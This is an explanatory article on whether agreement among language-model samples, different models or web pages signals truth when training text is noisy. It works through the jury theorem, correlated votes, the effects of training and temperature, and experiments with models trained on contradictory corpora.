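# Majority agreement and self-consistency as signals of correctness when training data is noisy

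## What agreement means for models trained on noisy text

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. That writing contains mistakes, propaganda and popular misconceptions as well as accurate statements. A *noisy corpus* is a body of training text in which some statements are false or contradict each other. In practice every large corpus is noisy, so a model may give a false answer to a factual question simply because many people wrote the falsehood down.

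Users often cannot check an answer directly, so a common substitute is to ask a model the same question many times, ask several models, or open several web pages, and then trust the most common answer. This is the *modal answer*, and its share of the votes is the *agreement rate*. When a model gives the same answer forty times out of forty, or ten websites make the same statement, the agreement is strong evidence if each answer or page could only have gone wrong for its own reason, because separate mistakes would rarely coincide. It may be very weak evidence if one cause could have made them all wrong.

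### Three groups of voters

Repeated samples from one model have the most in common, because they come from the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and usually the same prompt, and differ only in their random draws. If training left a wrong answer with a high probability, every sample is equally likely to produce it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a simple agreement check on four leading models. Each model wrote two independent responses to a factual question, judged whether they were consistent, and gave no answer if they were not. Over 4,326 questions, the check reduced wrong answers but also removed some correct ones. The check cannot catch an error that appears in both responses.

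Different models have different parameters, but their training text overlaps, their developers use similar methods, and some models learn from the output of others. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts, eight times each, asking them to name a tree, a tool, a flower and so on. Oak made up 95% of the trees, while in an older survey of American students, 31% named oak first. Any tree is an acceptable answer, so the agreement cannot be a sign of truth, but it gives an idea of how much agreement training alone produces in these models. Parikh concludes that a person who consults three assistants is drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution. That is a fair reading for one-word prompts, but it is a guess for harder questions.

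The third group is documents. Web pages copy one another, reprint the same press release, or rely on the same mistaken reference work, so ten pages that agree may come from only one independent source.

The groups also influence each other, because models are trained on documents and now write many of them. A falsehood that spreads on the web can therefore appear in all three counts, and a user who checks a model's answer against a web page may be checking it against the text the answer came from.

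### Next-token training and corpus frequency

A token is a word or a piece of a word. For any stretch of text, a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, explain. The first and largest stage of training, pre-training, runs through the corpus and compares these probabilities with the token that really came next. The model incurs a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that token:

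$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the context, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it, and $\pi$ is the model's probability. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize this total, the cross-entropy loss.

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, and that 60% of the passages in the corpus that answer it give the false one and 40% give the true one. If the model puts probability $q$ on the false answer, its average penalty (the cross-entropy loss) is $-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$. This is smallest at $q = 0.6$, where it equals 0.67. The penalty would be 2.77 for a model that put 99% on the true answer, and 1.85 for one that put 99% on the false answer. Training therefore pushes the model towards the mixture in its corpus, and away from the truth if the truth is in the minority. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help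 Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) gives the well-known general result that the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals the corpus's next-word distribution, although no real model can be expected to match it exactly.

Small models can come close to matching the frequencies in their training data. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained models from scratch on nine million text games they had generated, so they knew every frequency in the corpus. In one type of game, a scripted player gave up on a familiar tool 21% of the time after one failure and 57% after two. The trained models assigned probabilities of 22% and 56% to giving it up. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, gave existing models pairs of invented biographies that disagreed on one fact, such as where a person had studied.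 One model, GPT-2 XL, spread its probability over the competing answers, while a copy given only one version of each biography put nearly all its probability on a single answer.

The relevant frequency is how often an answer follows a particular wording of the question. The same question draws on different parts of the corpus when it is written like a medical exam than when it is written like a forum post. The share of false answers may differ a good deal between those parts, so a single figure such as 60% is a simplification.

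### Sampling, temperature and self-consistency

A program generates text by repeatedly drawing a token at random according to the model's probabilities and adding it to the text. Because this process, called sampling, is random, the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the rule, which is to raise each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay the same. At $T = 0.5$ a 60/40 split between two one-token answers becomes 69/31, and as $T$ approaches 0 the more probable answer is drawn every time. Lowering the temperature therefore raises the agreement rate whether or not the leading answer is true.

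Users do not always control a model's temperature. When Parikh requested temperature 0, the answers from 47 of the 105 models varied as much as before. These models included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards.

*Self-consistency* is the standard way of turning samples into a vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it in three steps:

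1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before its answer.
2. Sample many such responses. Their experiments used 40, at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7.
3. Discard the reasoning, extract the final answer from each response, and return the most frequent one.

With $N$ samples and final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$, the result is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if sample $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. The winner needs more votes than any other answer, which may be far fewer than half. The method also needs answers that a program can match with one another, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

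Wang and colleagues based self-consistency on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones are less likely to agree. This is plausible for arithmetic, where a mistake can happen at any step, and self-consistency raised scores on arithmetic benchmarks. It is much less plausible for questions that the model answers mainly from its training text.

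### A worked example

Return to the two-way question that the corpus answers falsely 60% of the time, and suppose that the model matches this frequency. A single sample is then false with probability 0.60. Now take 25 samples and return the majority answer. It is false whenever 13 or more samples are false:

$$\sum_{k=13}^{25} \binom{25}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{25-k} \approx 0.85$$

Taking a majority vote of 25 samples, instead of asking once, lowers the user's chance of getting the true answer from 40% to 15%. With 101 samples, the majority is false with a probability of about 0.98, and more samples push this towards 1. If the corpus were false 40% of the time instead of 60%, a majority vote of 25 would be false with a probability of only 0.15. Voting amplifies whichever answer the model is more likely to give, as the jury theorem states in general form.

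The same reasoning partly answers the question about forty identical answers. If all forty samples agree, we can be 95% confident that the model gives this answer at least 93% of the time. When the question is a matter of recall, more samples would make this already quite precise estimate of the model's behavior more precise, but they would add no evidence about whether the answer is correct.

The example assumes that the model's answers follow the frequencies in its corpus and that its reasoning does not favour the truth. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests this assumption with models trained from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main series put more than half of the probability on the correct solution. When the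 errors all came from a single false rule, models of every size in that series split the probability almost evenly. The assumption seems too pessimistic for some kinds of noise and about right for others.

### How later training changes the answers

Almost everyone uses models that developers have trained further after pre-training, first on example conversations, a step called supervised fine-tuning. This step uses the same penalty as pre-training, so it pulls the model towards the frequencies of a new and much smaller corpus. Parikh found that in OLMo 3.1 32B, an openly documented model, the share of answers matching the most common answer across all 105 models rose from 23% to 54% at this step and changed little afterwards. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two lines of models and reports that the main drop in variety came at supervised fine-tuning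 in one and at preference training in the other. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can also end up more varied than the text they are meant to imitate.

Preference training uses human feedback. Raters compare pairs of responses, and the training makes the preferred kind more probable while penalising departures from the starting model. Slocum and colleagues derive where this leads if it runs to its optimum. If a share $p$ of raters prefers response $y$ to the alternative, then

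$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, typically between 0.01 and 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$ the formula raises the raters' preferences to the tenth power. If the starting model gives two responses equal probability, an 80% preference for one of them becomes a 99.9999% chance of producing it.

In the 60/40 example, again with $\beta = 0.1$, if the raters share the misconception and 60% of them prefer the false answer, the model ends up giving it about 99% of the time. All forty samples would then give the same false answer in roughly 63% of attempts. If 60% of the raters prefer the true answer, the model gives it about 97% of the time, even though its corpus was mostly wrong. Real training runs need not reach the optimum, but the direction of the effect is clear enough. After this stage, agreement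 reflects the raters at least as much as the corpus, and a modest majority of raters can make the model look certain.

Reinforcement learning can also reward answers that a program has confirmed are correct, which pushes the model towards correct answers if it already produces them sometimes. In the game experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, rewarding wins lowered the rate of changing tools after one failure from 22% to 10%, because one failure was too little reason to change, and raised the rate after two failures from 56% to 77%, because two were enough. But when the right move appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions in the corpus, none of 90 training runs learned it, and the reward made it rarer. With four to eight times as much training at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it. A true answer with 40% of the probability, as in the example, would be much easier to reinforce.

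A similar narrowing appears in *What Broke & Why* (2026), which describes a small experiment on the model Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on a single try by 2.1 percentage points, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 tries fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. On more problems, then, none of the 64 tries produced a correct answer for a majority vote to select.

Noisy training text makes agreement rates harder to interpret, even when a model is well calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives 70% probability are correct about 70% of the time. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reproduce measurements in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, and they note that later training can disturb this. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026)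 attribute the change to rewards that concentrate probability on an answer with even a slight advantage. Even before reinforcement learning, calibration is an average over many questions, most of which the corpus probably answers correctly, so good calibration overall doesn't guarantee good calibration on the questions that the corpus mostly gets wrong.

### Scattered errors, shared errors and coherent falsehoods

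Suppose that 10 of a model's 40 samples give the correct answer and 30 are wrong. If the wrong samples divide evenly among 15 different answers, each of those answers gets two votes, and the correct answer wins with an agreement rate of only 25%. If all 30 give the same wrong answer, that answer wins with 75%. A vote whose most common answer is wrong is a *false majority*. The model is equally inaccurate in both cases, so whether a false majority occurs in this example depends only on how the errors are spread.

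*Scattered errors* are wrong answers that differ from one another and so split their votes. For example, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. Errors of this kind often come from gaps in the corpus. When the model has no birthday to reproduce, it has 364 wrong dates to choose from, so repeated guesses will probably differ, and that disagreement is a useful warning.

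However, gaps in what models have learned do not always lead to scattered wrong answers, because models may tend towards the same guess. When Parikh asked for any word at all, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". On a yes-or-no question, wrong answers cannot scatter because only one wrong answer is possible.

*Shared errors* occur when many voters give the same wrong answer because of a common cause. Many people believe Sydney is the capital of Australia because it is the country's largest and best-known city, so asking more of them produces more votes for Sydney. A corpus that repeats the mistake can pass it on to every sample from a model, and to every model trained on the same pages.

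A *coherent falsehood* is a false rule or story applied in the same way throughout a body of text. In astrology, for example, horoscope columns use roughly the same table of signs to derive people's characters from their birth dates, so their descriptions of Leos agree with one another and fit their descriptions of Virgos. Someone who checks one horoscope against another will mostly find confirmation. The mistaken claim that Sydney is Australia's capital is easier to expose, because text about where the Australian parliament meets contradicts it. Krestnikov built an artificial coherent falsehood by replacing names throughout a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo".

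## What probability theory says about majority votes

In the example of a corpus that was wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of 25 samples was wrong 85% of the time. The general result dates from 1785, when Condorcet asked how a jury's accuracy depends on its size. The mathematics is the same for jurors, models and samples from one model, because it uses only each voter's probability of being right and how the votes are correlated.

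### Condorcet's jury theorem

Grofman, Owen and Feld, in *13 theorems in search of truth*, give the assumptions in their usual modern form:

- There are two possible answers, and exactly one is correct.
- Every voter has the same probability $p$ of choosing the correct answer.
- The votes are independent, so learning that some voters are right does not change the probability that the others are.
- The answer with more than half of the votes wins.

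They also assume that the two answers are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. The theorem then adds that each voter is better than chance, $p > 1/2$. For an odd number of voters $n$, which rules out ties, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

and this probability rises with $n$ and tends to 1. At $p = 0.6$, as List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculate, a majority of 11 voters is right with probability 0.753 and a majority of 101 with probability 0.979.

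To see why, suppose that $n = 2m+1$ people have voted and two more arrive. The newcomers can change the result only if the vote so far is $m+1$ to $m$ and both of them side with the losing answer. They may rescue a wrong result or spoil a right one, and the net change in the majority's accuracy is

$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{2m+1}{m}\,\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]^{m+1}(2p-1)$$

Only the last factor can be negative, so adding two voters makes the majority more likely to be right if $p$ is above one half, less likely if $p$ is below it, and no more or less likely if $p$ is exactly one half. At $p = 0.4$, the majority among 11 voters is right with probability 0.247, and among 101 voters with probability 0.021.

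If each voter is only slightly better than chance, a majority needs many voters to be reliable. About 65 independent voters are enough for 95% accuracy at $p = 0.6$, but at $p = 0.51$ it takes about 6,800. The voters don't have to be equally accurate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the majority's accuracy still tends to 1 as voters are added if each voter's probability of being right exceeds one half by at least some fixed margin. However, it may no longer rise with every added voter. If one voter is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, the majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, which is worse than the first voter alone.

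### More than two answers

Self-consistency often has to choose among more than two answers. List and Goodin extended the theorem to plurality voting, in which the modal answer wins even without a majority. Suppose that each voter independently gives answer $j$ with probability $p_j$, and that answer $i$ is correct. If

$$p_i > p_j \quad \text{for every } j \neq i$$

then the correct answer is more likely to win than any other answer, and its probability of winning tends to 1 as votes accumulate. The voters can be quite bad. In one of List and Goodin's calculations each voter is right 35% of the time, and the four wrong answers have probabilities of 20%, 15%, 15% and 15%. The correct answer wins 51% of votes among 11 people and 97% of votes among 101.

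The condition compares the correct answer with each wrong answer separately. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and splits the other 70% evenly among ten wrong answers, so each has 7%. In 40 samples, we expect 12 votes for the correct answer and about 3 for each wrong one, so the correct answer nearly always gets the most votes.

Now suppose that the model gives one misconception 35% of the time and nine other wrong answers share another 35%. The model is still right 30% of the time, well above the 9% expected from guessing among 11 answers, but the misconception is now its most common answer. The correct answer still wins by luck in about 31% of votes with 40 samples. This falls to about 10% with 400 samples and 2% with 1,000.

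### Correlated votes

Independence is the assumption that real voters are least likely to satisfy. Let $X_i$ be 1 if voter $i$ is right and 0 if not. Each $X_i$ has variance $p(1-p)$. Suppose that every pair of voters has the same correlation $r$, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Each pair then has covariance $r\,p(1-p)$. Adding up the $n$ variances and the $n(n-1)$ covariances, and dividing by $n^2$, gives the variance of the share of correct votes:

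$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i X_i\right) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)r\bigr]$$

Independent voters would have only the first factor. The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent votes that would produce the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, credit the factor $1+(n-1)r$ to Philip Boland (1989) and Krishna Ladha (1992).

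For $n = 40$ and $r = 0.3$, the factor is 12.7 and the effective number is 3.1, so forty votes carry about as much information as three independent ones. At $p = 0.6$, the share of correct votes would typically differ from 60% by about 8 percentage points if the voters were independent, and by 28 points with this correlation. Adding voters hardly helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/r$, which is 3.3 here.

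The formula describes how much the share of correct votes varies, which is only a rough guide to how often the majority is right. Kaniovski (2008) proved that positive correlation lowers a jury's accuracy in one model of dependence, but also found a family of distributions in which correlation has no effect on accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, therefore had to assume a particular form of dependence to estimate how much correlation lowered the majority's accuracy when three models made daily stock calls. The correlation was 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. The estimated accuracy of their majority was 59.9%, compared with 64.9% for independent voters.

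### Independent on each question, correlated across questions

Samples from one model are independent on a fixed question, as ideal voters would be, because the program makes fresh random draws for each one. Even so, many of the samples often get the same question wrong.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, explain how both can be true. They imagine a government that asks a group of economists whether a recession is coming and prevents them from talking to one another. The economists still read the same bank figures and rely on the same theories, so if the figures are misleading, most of them will be wrong together. Their votes are independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences more than one of them. For samples from a model, the shared influences are the parameters and the prompt, which are fixed once we choose the model and the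 question.

Across questions, the correlation comes back. Let $p_k$ be the probability that a sample is right on question $k$, and $\bar p$ its average over all questions. Two samples are both right on question $k$ with probability $p_k^2$, and the average of $p_k^2$ exceeds $\bar p^2$ by exactly the variance of $p_k$. The correlation between two samples is therefore

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_k)}{\bar p\,(1 - \bar p)}$$

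as Fortuna and Bertalanič note. It measures how unequal the questions are in difficulty for this model.

Suppose a model answers a set of two-way questions. On 70% of them it is right with probability 0.8, and on the other 30%, where its training corpus mostly repeats a falsehood, it is right with probability 0.2. A single sample is then right with probability $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 62\%$. The formula gives $r = 0.32$, so forty samples are again equivalent to about three independent votes. If one sample is wrong, the probability that the next is also wrong rises from 38% to 58%, because the first mistake suggests that the question is among the difficult 30%.

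With majority voting over many samples, the model gets nearly all of the first kind of question right and nearly all of the second kind wrong. Its accuracy on the whole set is 66% with three samples, 68% with five and 70% with 25, and it stays at 70% with more.

The agreement rate is about 80% both on questions where the model favours the truth and on questions where it favours the falsehood, so it does not distinguish them. Suppose that 25 samples split 20 to 5, and that neither answer was more likely beforehand. This split is equally probable on both kinds of question, so the leading answer is true with probability 70%, because the model favours the truth on 70% of the questions. The probability would still be 70% if the vote were unanimous.

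The two agreement rates are equal here because the example uses 0.8 and 0.2. If the model were right with probability 0.4 on the difficult questions, its agreement rate there would be only about 60%, which would be a useful warning, but the accuracy of voting would still tend to 70%. Only measurement can show which case a real model's difficult questions resemble more.

Fortuna and Bertalanič proved the general rule that the accuracy of plurality voting approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct, as the number of samples grows. They also tested it on 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and five benchmarks. They estimated how often each model gave each answer to a question, and used these frequencies to predict the accuracy of votes with 1 to 30 samples. The predictions were off by 0.48 percentage points on average.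 This is good evidence that treating samples on each question as independent is accurate enough in practice, at least for models of up to 20 billion parameters.

Voting can also make a model less accurate across a set of questions, even if single samples are right more often than not. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which each voter is right 99% of the time on the easy half of the problems and 49% of the time on the difficult half. One voter is right on 74% of problems. A group of 101 is right on about 71%, and a huge group is right on only 50%, because it gets every difficult problem wrong.

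The average correlation does not determine whether voting raises or lowers accuracy. A model that is always right on 34% of two-way questions and right with probability 0.42 on the rest has a single-sample accuracy of 62% and a correlation of 0.32, the same as in the 70/30 example. But voting lowers this model's accuracy to 34%, while it raises the other's to 70%. Fortuna and Bertalanič proved that for two-way questions the change in accuracy, up or down, is at most $2\bar p(1-\bar p)(1-r)$, which is 32 percentage points for both models.

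Dietrich and Spiekermann found a condition under which larger groups are never less accurate on average than smaller ones. For every margin $\varepsilon$, problems on which voters are right with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$ must be at least as common as problems on which they are right with probability $1/2 - \varepsilon$. As the group grows, its accuracy then tends to the share of problems on which voters are better than chance, plus half the share on which they are exactly at chance. The 70/30 example satisfies this condition, since problems at 0.8 are more common than problems at 0.2. The example with 0.99 and 0.49 does not, because it has problems at 0.49 but none at 0.51.

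### Why votes alone cannot identify the truth

Suppose 40 samples split 24 to 16 on a two-way question. If each sample is right with probability 0.6, the leading answer is about 26 times as likely to be true as the other, but if that probability is 0.4, it is only about 1/26 as likely. The split is equally probable in both cases.

Statisticians call a quantity unidentified if different values of it would produce exactly the same data. The argument for votes has three steps:

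1. The votes depend only on the probability with which the voters give each answer.
2. The same probabilities can arise because the popular answer is true, or because it is a shared falsehood.
3. Any rule that looks only at the votes must therefore return the same answer in both situations, so it is wrong in one of them.

The jury theorem avoids this problem by assuming that $p$ is above one half. Its conclusions all depend on this assumption, which comes from outside the vote.

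Asking the voters how confident they are does not solve the problem, at least not in general. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proved this with two questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. Most of the people they asked said yes to both. Columbia is a capital, but Philadelphia is only a large and famous city, and the capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg. In their model of the two questions, voters start from the same background beliefs, receive one private clue each, and update perfectly by the rules of probability:

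| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Probability of yes before any clue | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share voting yes if yes is true | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share voting yes if no is true | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Actual share voting yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of a yes voter | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of a no voter | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Average prediction of the yes share | 81% | 42% |

The votes and confidences are identical for both questions, but the correct answers are opposite. Only the last row distinguishes the questions. Prelec and colleagues therefore asked people to predict how others would vote, and chose whichever answer was more popular than predicted. For both questions, 67% vote yes. Voters expect 81% for Philadelphia, so the method returns "no", and 42% for Columbia, so it returns "yes".

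In experiments with 490 questions, this method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge. The method works if voters know something about how people would vote in each situation, and if some of them have the relevant evidence. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that misleading evidence can still produce a wrong answer.

The agreement rate can still be informative on average. In simulations from *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (McCoy, 2018), majorities of 90% were right about 90% of the time, while majorities of 55% were barely better than chance. In this model, an answer with 90% of the votes is false only if it would have drawn more than 90% had it been true, and few of the simulated questions met that condition. But the simulation chose its questions at random from a known range of possibilities, and for a real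 question, that range also cannot be learned from the votes alone.

Outside information can also come from the content of the answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined mathematical problems on which most models in a group were wrong but at least one was right. Counting votes fails on all of these by definition. A model that compared the reasoning at the points where the answers diverged found the correct answer in 65% of cases on one benchmark and 82% on another.

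### Replies from social epistemology

Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem is one reply to the identification argument. It shows that majority voting can still help when shared causes influence the voters. If voters find problems easy more often than they find them correspondingly difficult, a large group is still more likely to be right than one voter.

This seems right as a claim about averages, but we can only learn how many problems are easy from questions whose answers we already know, not from the votes. The average is also a poor guide when a question resembles known misconceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between the theorem's two main assumptions, that voters are independent and that they do better than chance. Independence becomes more plausible as we hold more of the voters' shared circumstances fixed, but some of those circumstances will be misleading,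 and voters will then do worse than chance.

Another reply is that voters may bring new evidence. If ten doctors each run a separate test on the same patient, each vote adds information about the patient, and agreement becomes much stronger evidence, though something in the patient's body could still make every test fail in the same way. More samples from one model add less, because a majority vote among them can correct occasional calculation errors but adds no new evidence about the facts.

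A harder objection comes from the debate about coherence. The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it very probable. For example, suppose a question has 100 equally likely answers, and each witness is right 10% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random. If two witnesses agree, their answer has a 55% probability of being true. If three agree, the probability is 93%. No one needs to know in advance which witnesses are good, so agreement alone seems to reveal the truth here.

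But the calculation relies on outside information that the witnesses are independent and that each is better than chance. If each were right only 1% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve, three matching answers would leave the probability that the answer is correct at 1%. Critics of the coherence argument, such as Erik Olsson in *Against Coherence* (2005), argue that agreement provides little evidence without these conditions.

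Even a small chance that the second condition fails makes agreement much weaker evidence of truth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all three witnesses are repeating a single source, which is itself right 10% of the time. The probability that their answer is true when they agree then falls from 93% to 11%. Three independent witnesses this unreliable would agree about once in 930 attempts, whereas three who share a source always agree, so their agreement is mostly evidence that they share one. Even a 1% chance of a common source lowers the probability to 18%.

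Likewise, when a story's details fit together, that is evidence against scattered errors but not against a coherent falsehood, such as the horoscope writers' shared table of signs.

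## Experiments that train models on contradictory text

Votes alone cannot show whether a popular answer is true, so experiments need some outside knowledge of the truth. Researchers can get it by building the training corpus themselves. They choose the facts or problems, decide how often the text contains errors about them and of what kind, train a model on the text, and measure how much probability the model gives to each answer. They therefore know what share of the passages on a question are false, which nobody knows for the web. However, the models are usually small and the text is artificial.

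The most common answer from a model trained on a half-wrong corpus could be correct for two reasons. The errors may be spread across different wrong answers, so that no single one gets as much probability as the correct answer. Or training may give correct answers more probability in total than their share of the corpus. The experiments below give strong evidence for the first explanation and weaker evidence for the second.

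### Chess players whose mistakes cancel

Chess is convenient for this purpose because ratings measure how well people and programs play. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in text records of games, drawn from a collection of about a billion that people had played on the website Lichess. The models never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300, and a third from those up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths.

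At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most probable move, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500. The 1000 model therefore played nearly 500 points above any player in its training data. This advantage disappeared at a temperature of 1.

Zhang and colleagues proved why temperature matters. Suppose $k$ players contribute equally to the corpus, and player $i$ makes move $y$ in position $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. The model with the lowest cross-entropy loss gives each move the players' average probability:

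$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

If the model draws its moves from this mixture, the expected quality of its moves is the average of the players' own, which can't exceed the best player's. As the temperature approaches zero, the model plays whichever move has the highest average probability, which amounts to a vote among the players. The proof shows that a low enough temperature lets the model beat the best player if and only if always playing the move that wins this vote would. A single player who knows the best move but sometimes moves at random meets this condition, as does a group in which each player is perfect in some kinds of position and random in the others.

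At a low temperature, if 40% of players find the best move in a position and the others all make different mistakes, the model plays the best move. But if the others all make the same mistake, the model makes it too.

The players' mistakes seem to have been mostly scattered. Lowering the temperature of the 1000 model from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This is consistent with weak players usually making reasonable moves and occasionally blundering, with different players blundering at different moments.

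The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and the researchers suggest that its data were not varied enough. In positions common enough to measure, players' moves varied less when the rating limit was 1500 than when it was 1300 or 1000. On this view, a 1000 player resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, but the same is not true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player, so there is less noise for a vote to remove. This is plausible, but the other two models also stopped near 1500, so perhaps a model of this size that plays from text alone cannot get much further on any data.

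### Writers who know different things

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made uncorrelated errors an explicit condition for this kind of improvement and tested it with facts instead of chess moves. They invented a network of people, places and other entities so that the model couldn't rely on anything it had read before. Each simulated writer knew a random share of the facts, such as 20%, and held a randomly chosen wrong belief about every other fact. They then trained GPT-2, an existing model, further on ten million paragraphs by these writers.

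With 100 writers who were each correct on 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% of the facts right at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%. On a typical fact, about 20 of the writers gave the correct name, while the other 80 gave many different wrong names.

Abreu and colleagues point out that people who know little about a subject often share their misconceptions, so a vote may fail. A model can still do better than its sources if people write more about the subjects they know. Suppose that 10 doctors know the answer to a medical question and 90 other people share a misconception. If everyone writes equally often, 90% of the text is false. If each doctor writes 20 passages and each of the others writes one, the doctors produce 200 passages against 90, and 69% of the text is true.

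In the researchers' test of this idea, each writer knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain topics. The model's accuracy rose as the writers kept more closely to the topics they knew, and approached 100% with enough writers. However, the writers' errors appear to have been random replacements, so the result is better evidence about uneven expertise than about a misconception that most people share.

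### Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem

In the chess and fact experiments, scattering alone could explain why the correct answer won. Krestnikov tried to measure whether training also gives the truth more than its share of the probability. Each main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with a correct and a wrong step-by-step solution.

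The wrong solutions are either random or coherent. In the random version, a program inserts a plausible mistake into one step, such as turning $6x + 15 - 4x$ into $2x + 11$. In the coherent version, the same false rule applies to every problem of a given type. One such rule multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so $3(2x+5)$ always becomes $6x+5$.

Such studies usually test whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. This test can mislead, because a model can pass it on every problem while putting half of its probability on errors. Suppose a model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong, and a problem has $N$ equally likely wrong solutions. The model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one $0.5/N$. With $N = 12$, roughly the average in Krestnikov's corpus, the correct solution is 12 times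 as probable as any single wrong one.

Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the program could have written. If the correct solution has probability $c$ and the $n$ possible wrong ones have probabilities $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the correct solution's share is

$$s = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + \dots + w_n}$$

A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in such a corpus has a share of exactly 50%, however many forms the errors could take. The table compares this measure with the usual test:

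| Parameters | Share, random errors | Usual test passed, random errors | Share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model assigned the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, nine points more than frequency alone would predict. The usual test overstated this advantage about fourfold. At the same size, the share was almost identical, 59.4%, when each problem appeared only once in the corpus, with either a right or a wrong solution. With that corpus, the effect was already present at 12 million parameters.

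The low shares of the smaller models do not show that they favour errors, because small models also assign some probability to solutions that never occurred in the data. On a related corpus with no errors, the correct solution's share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64% at 3.5 million. That much misplaced probability could hide a small preference for the truth.

The shares for one false rule are close to 50% at every size. They are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions are a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get more probability. For problems whose two solutions have the same length, the shares are between 47% and 49%.

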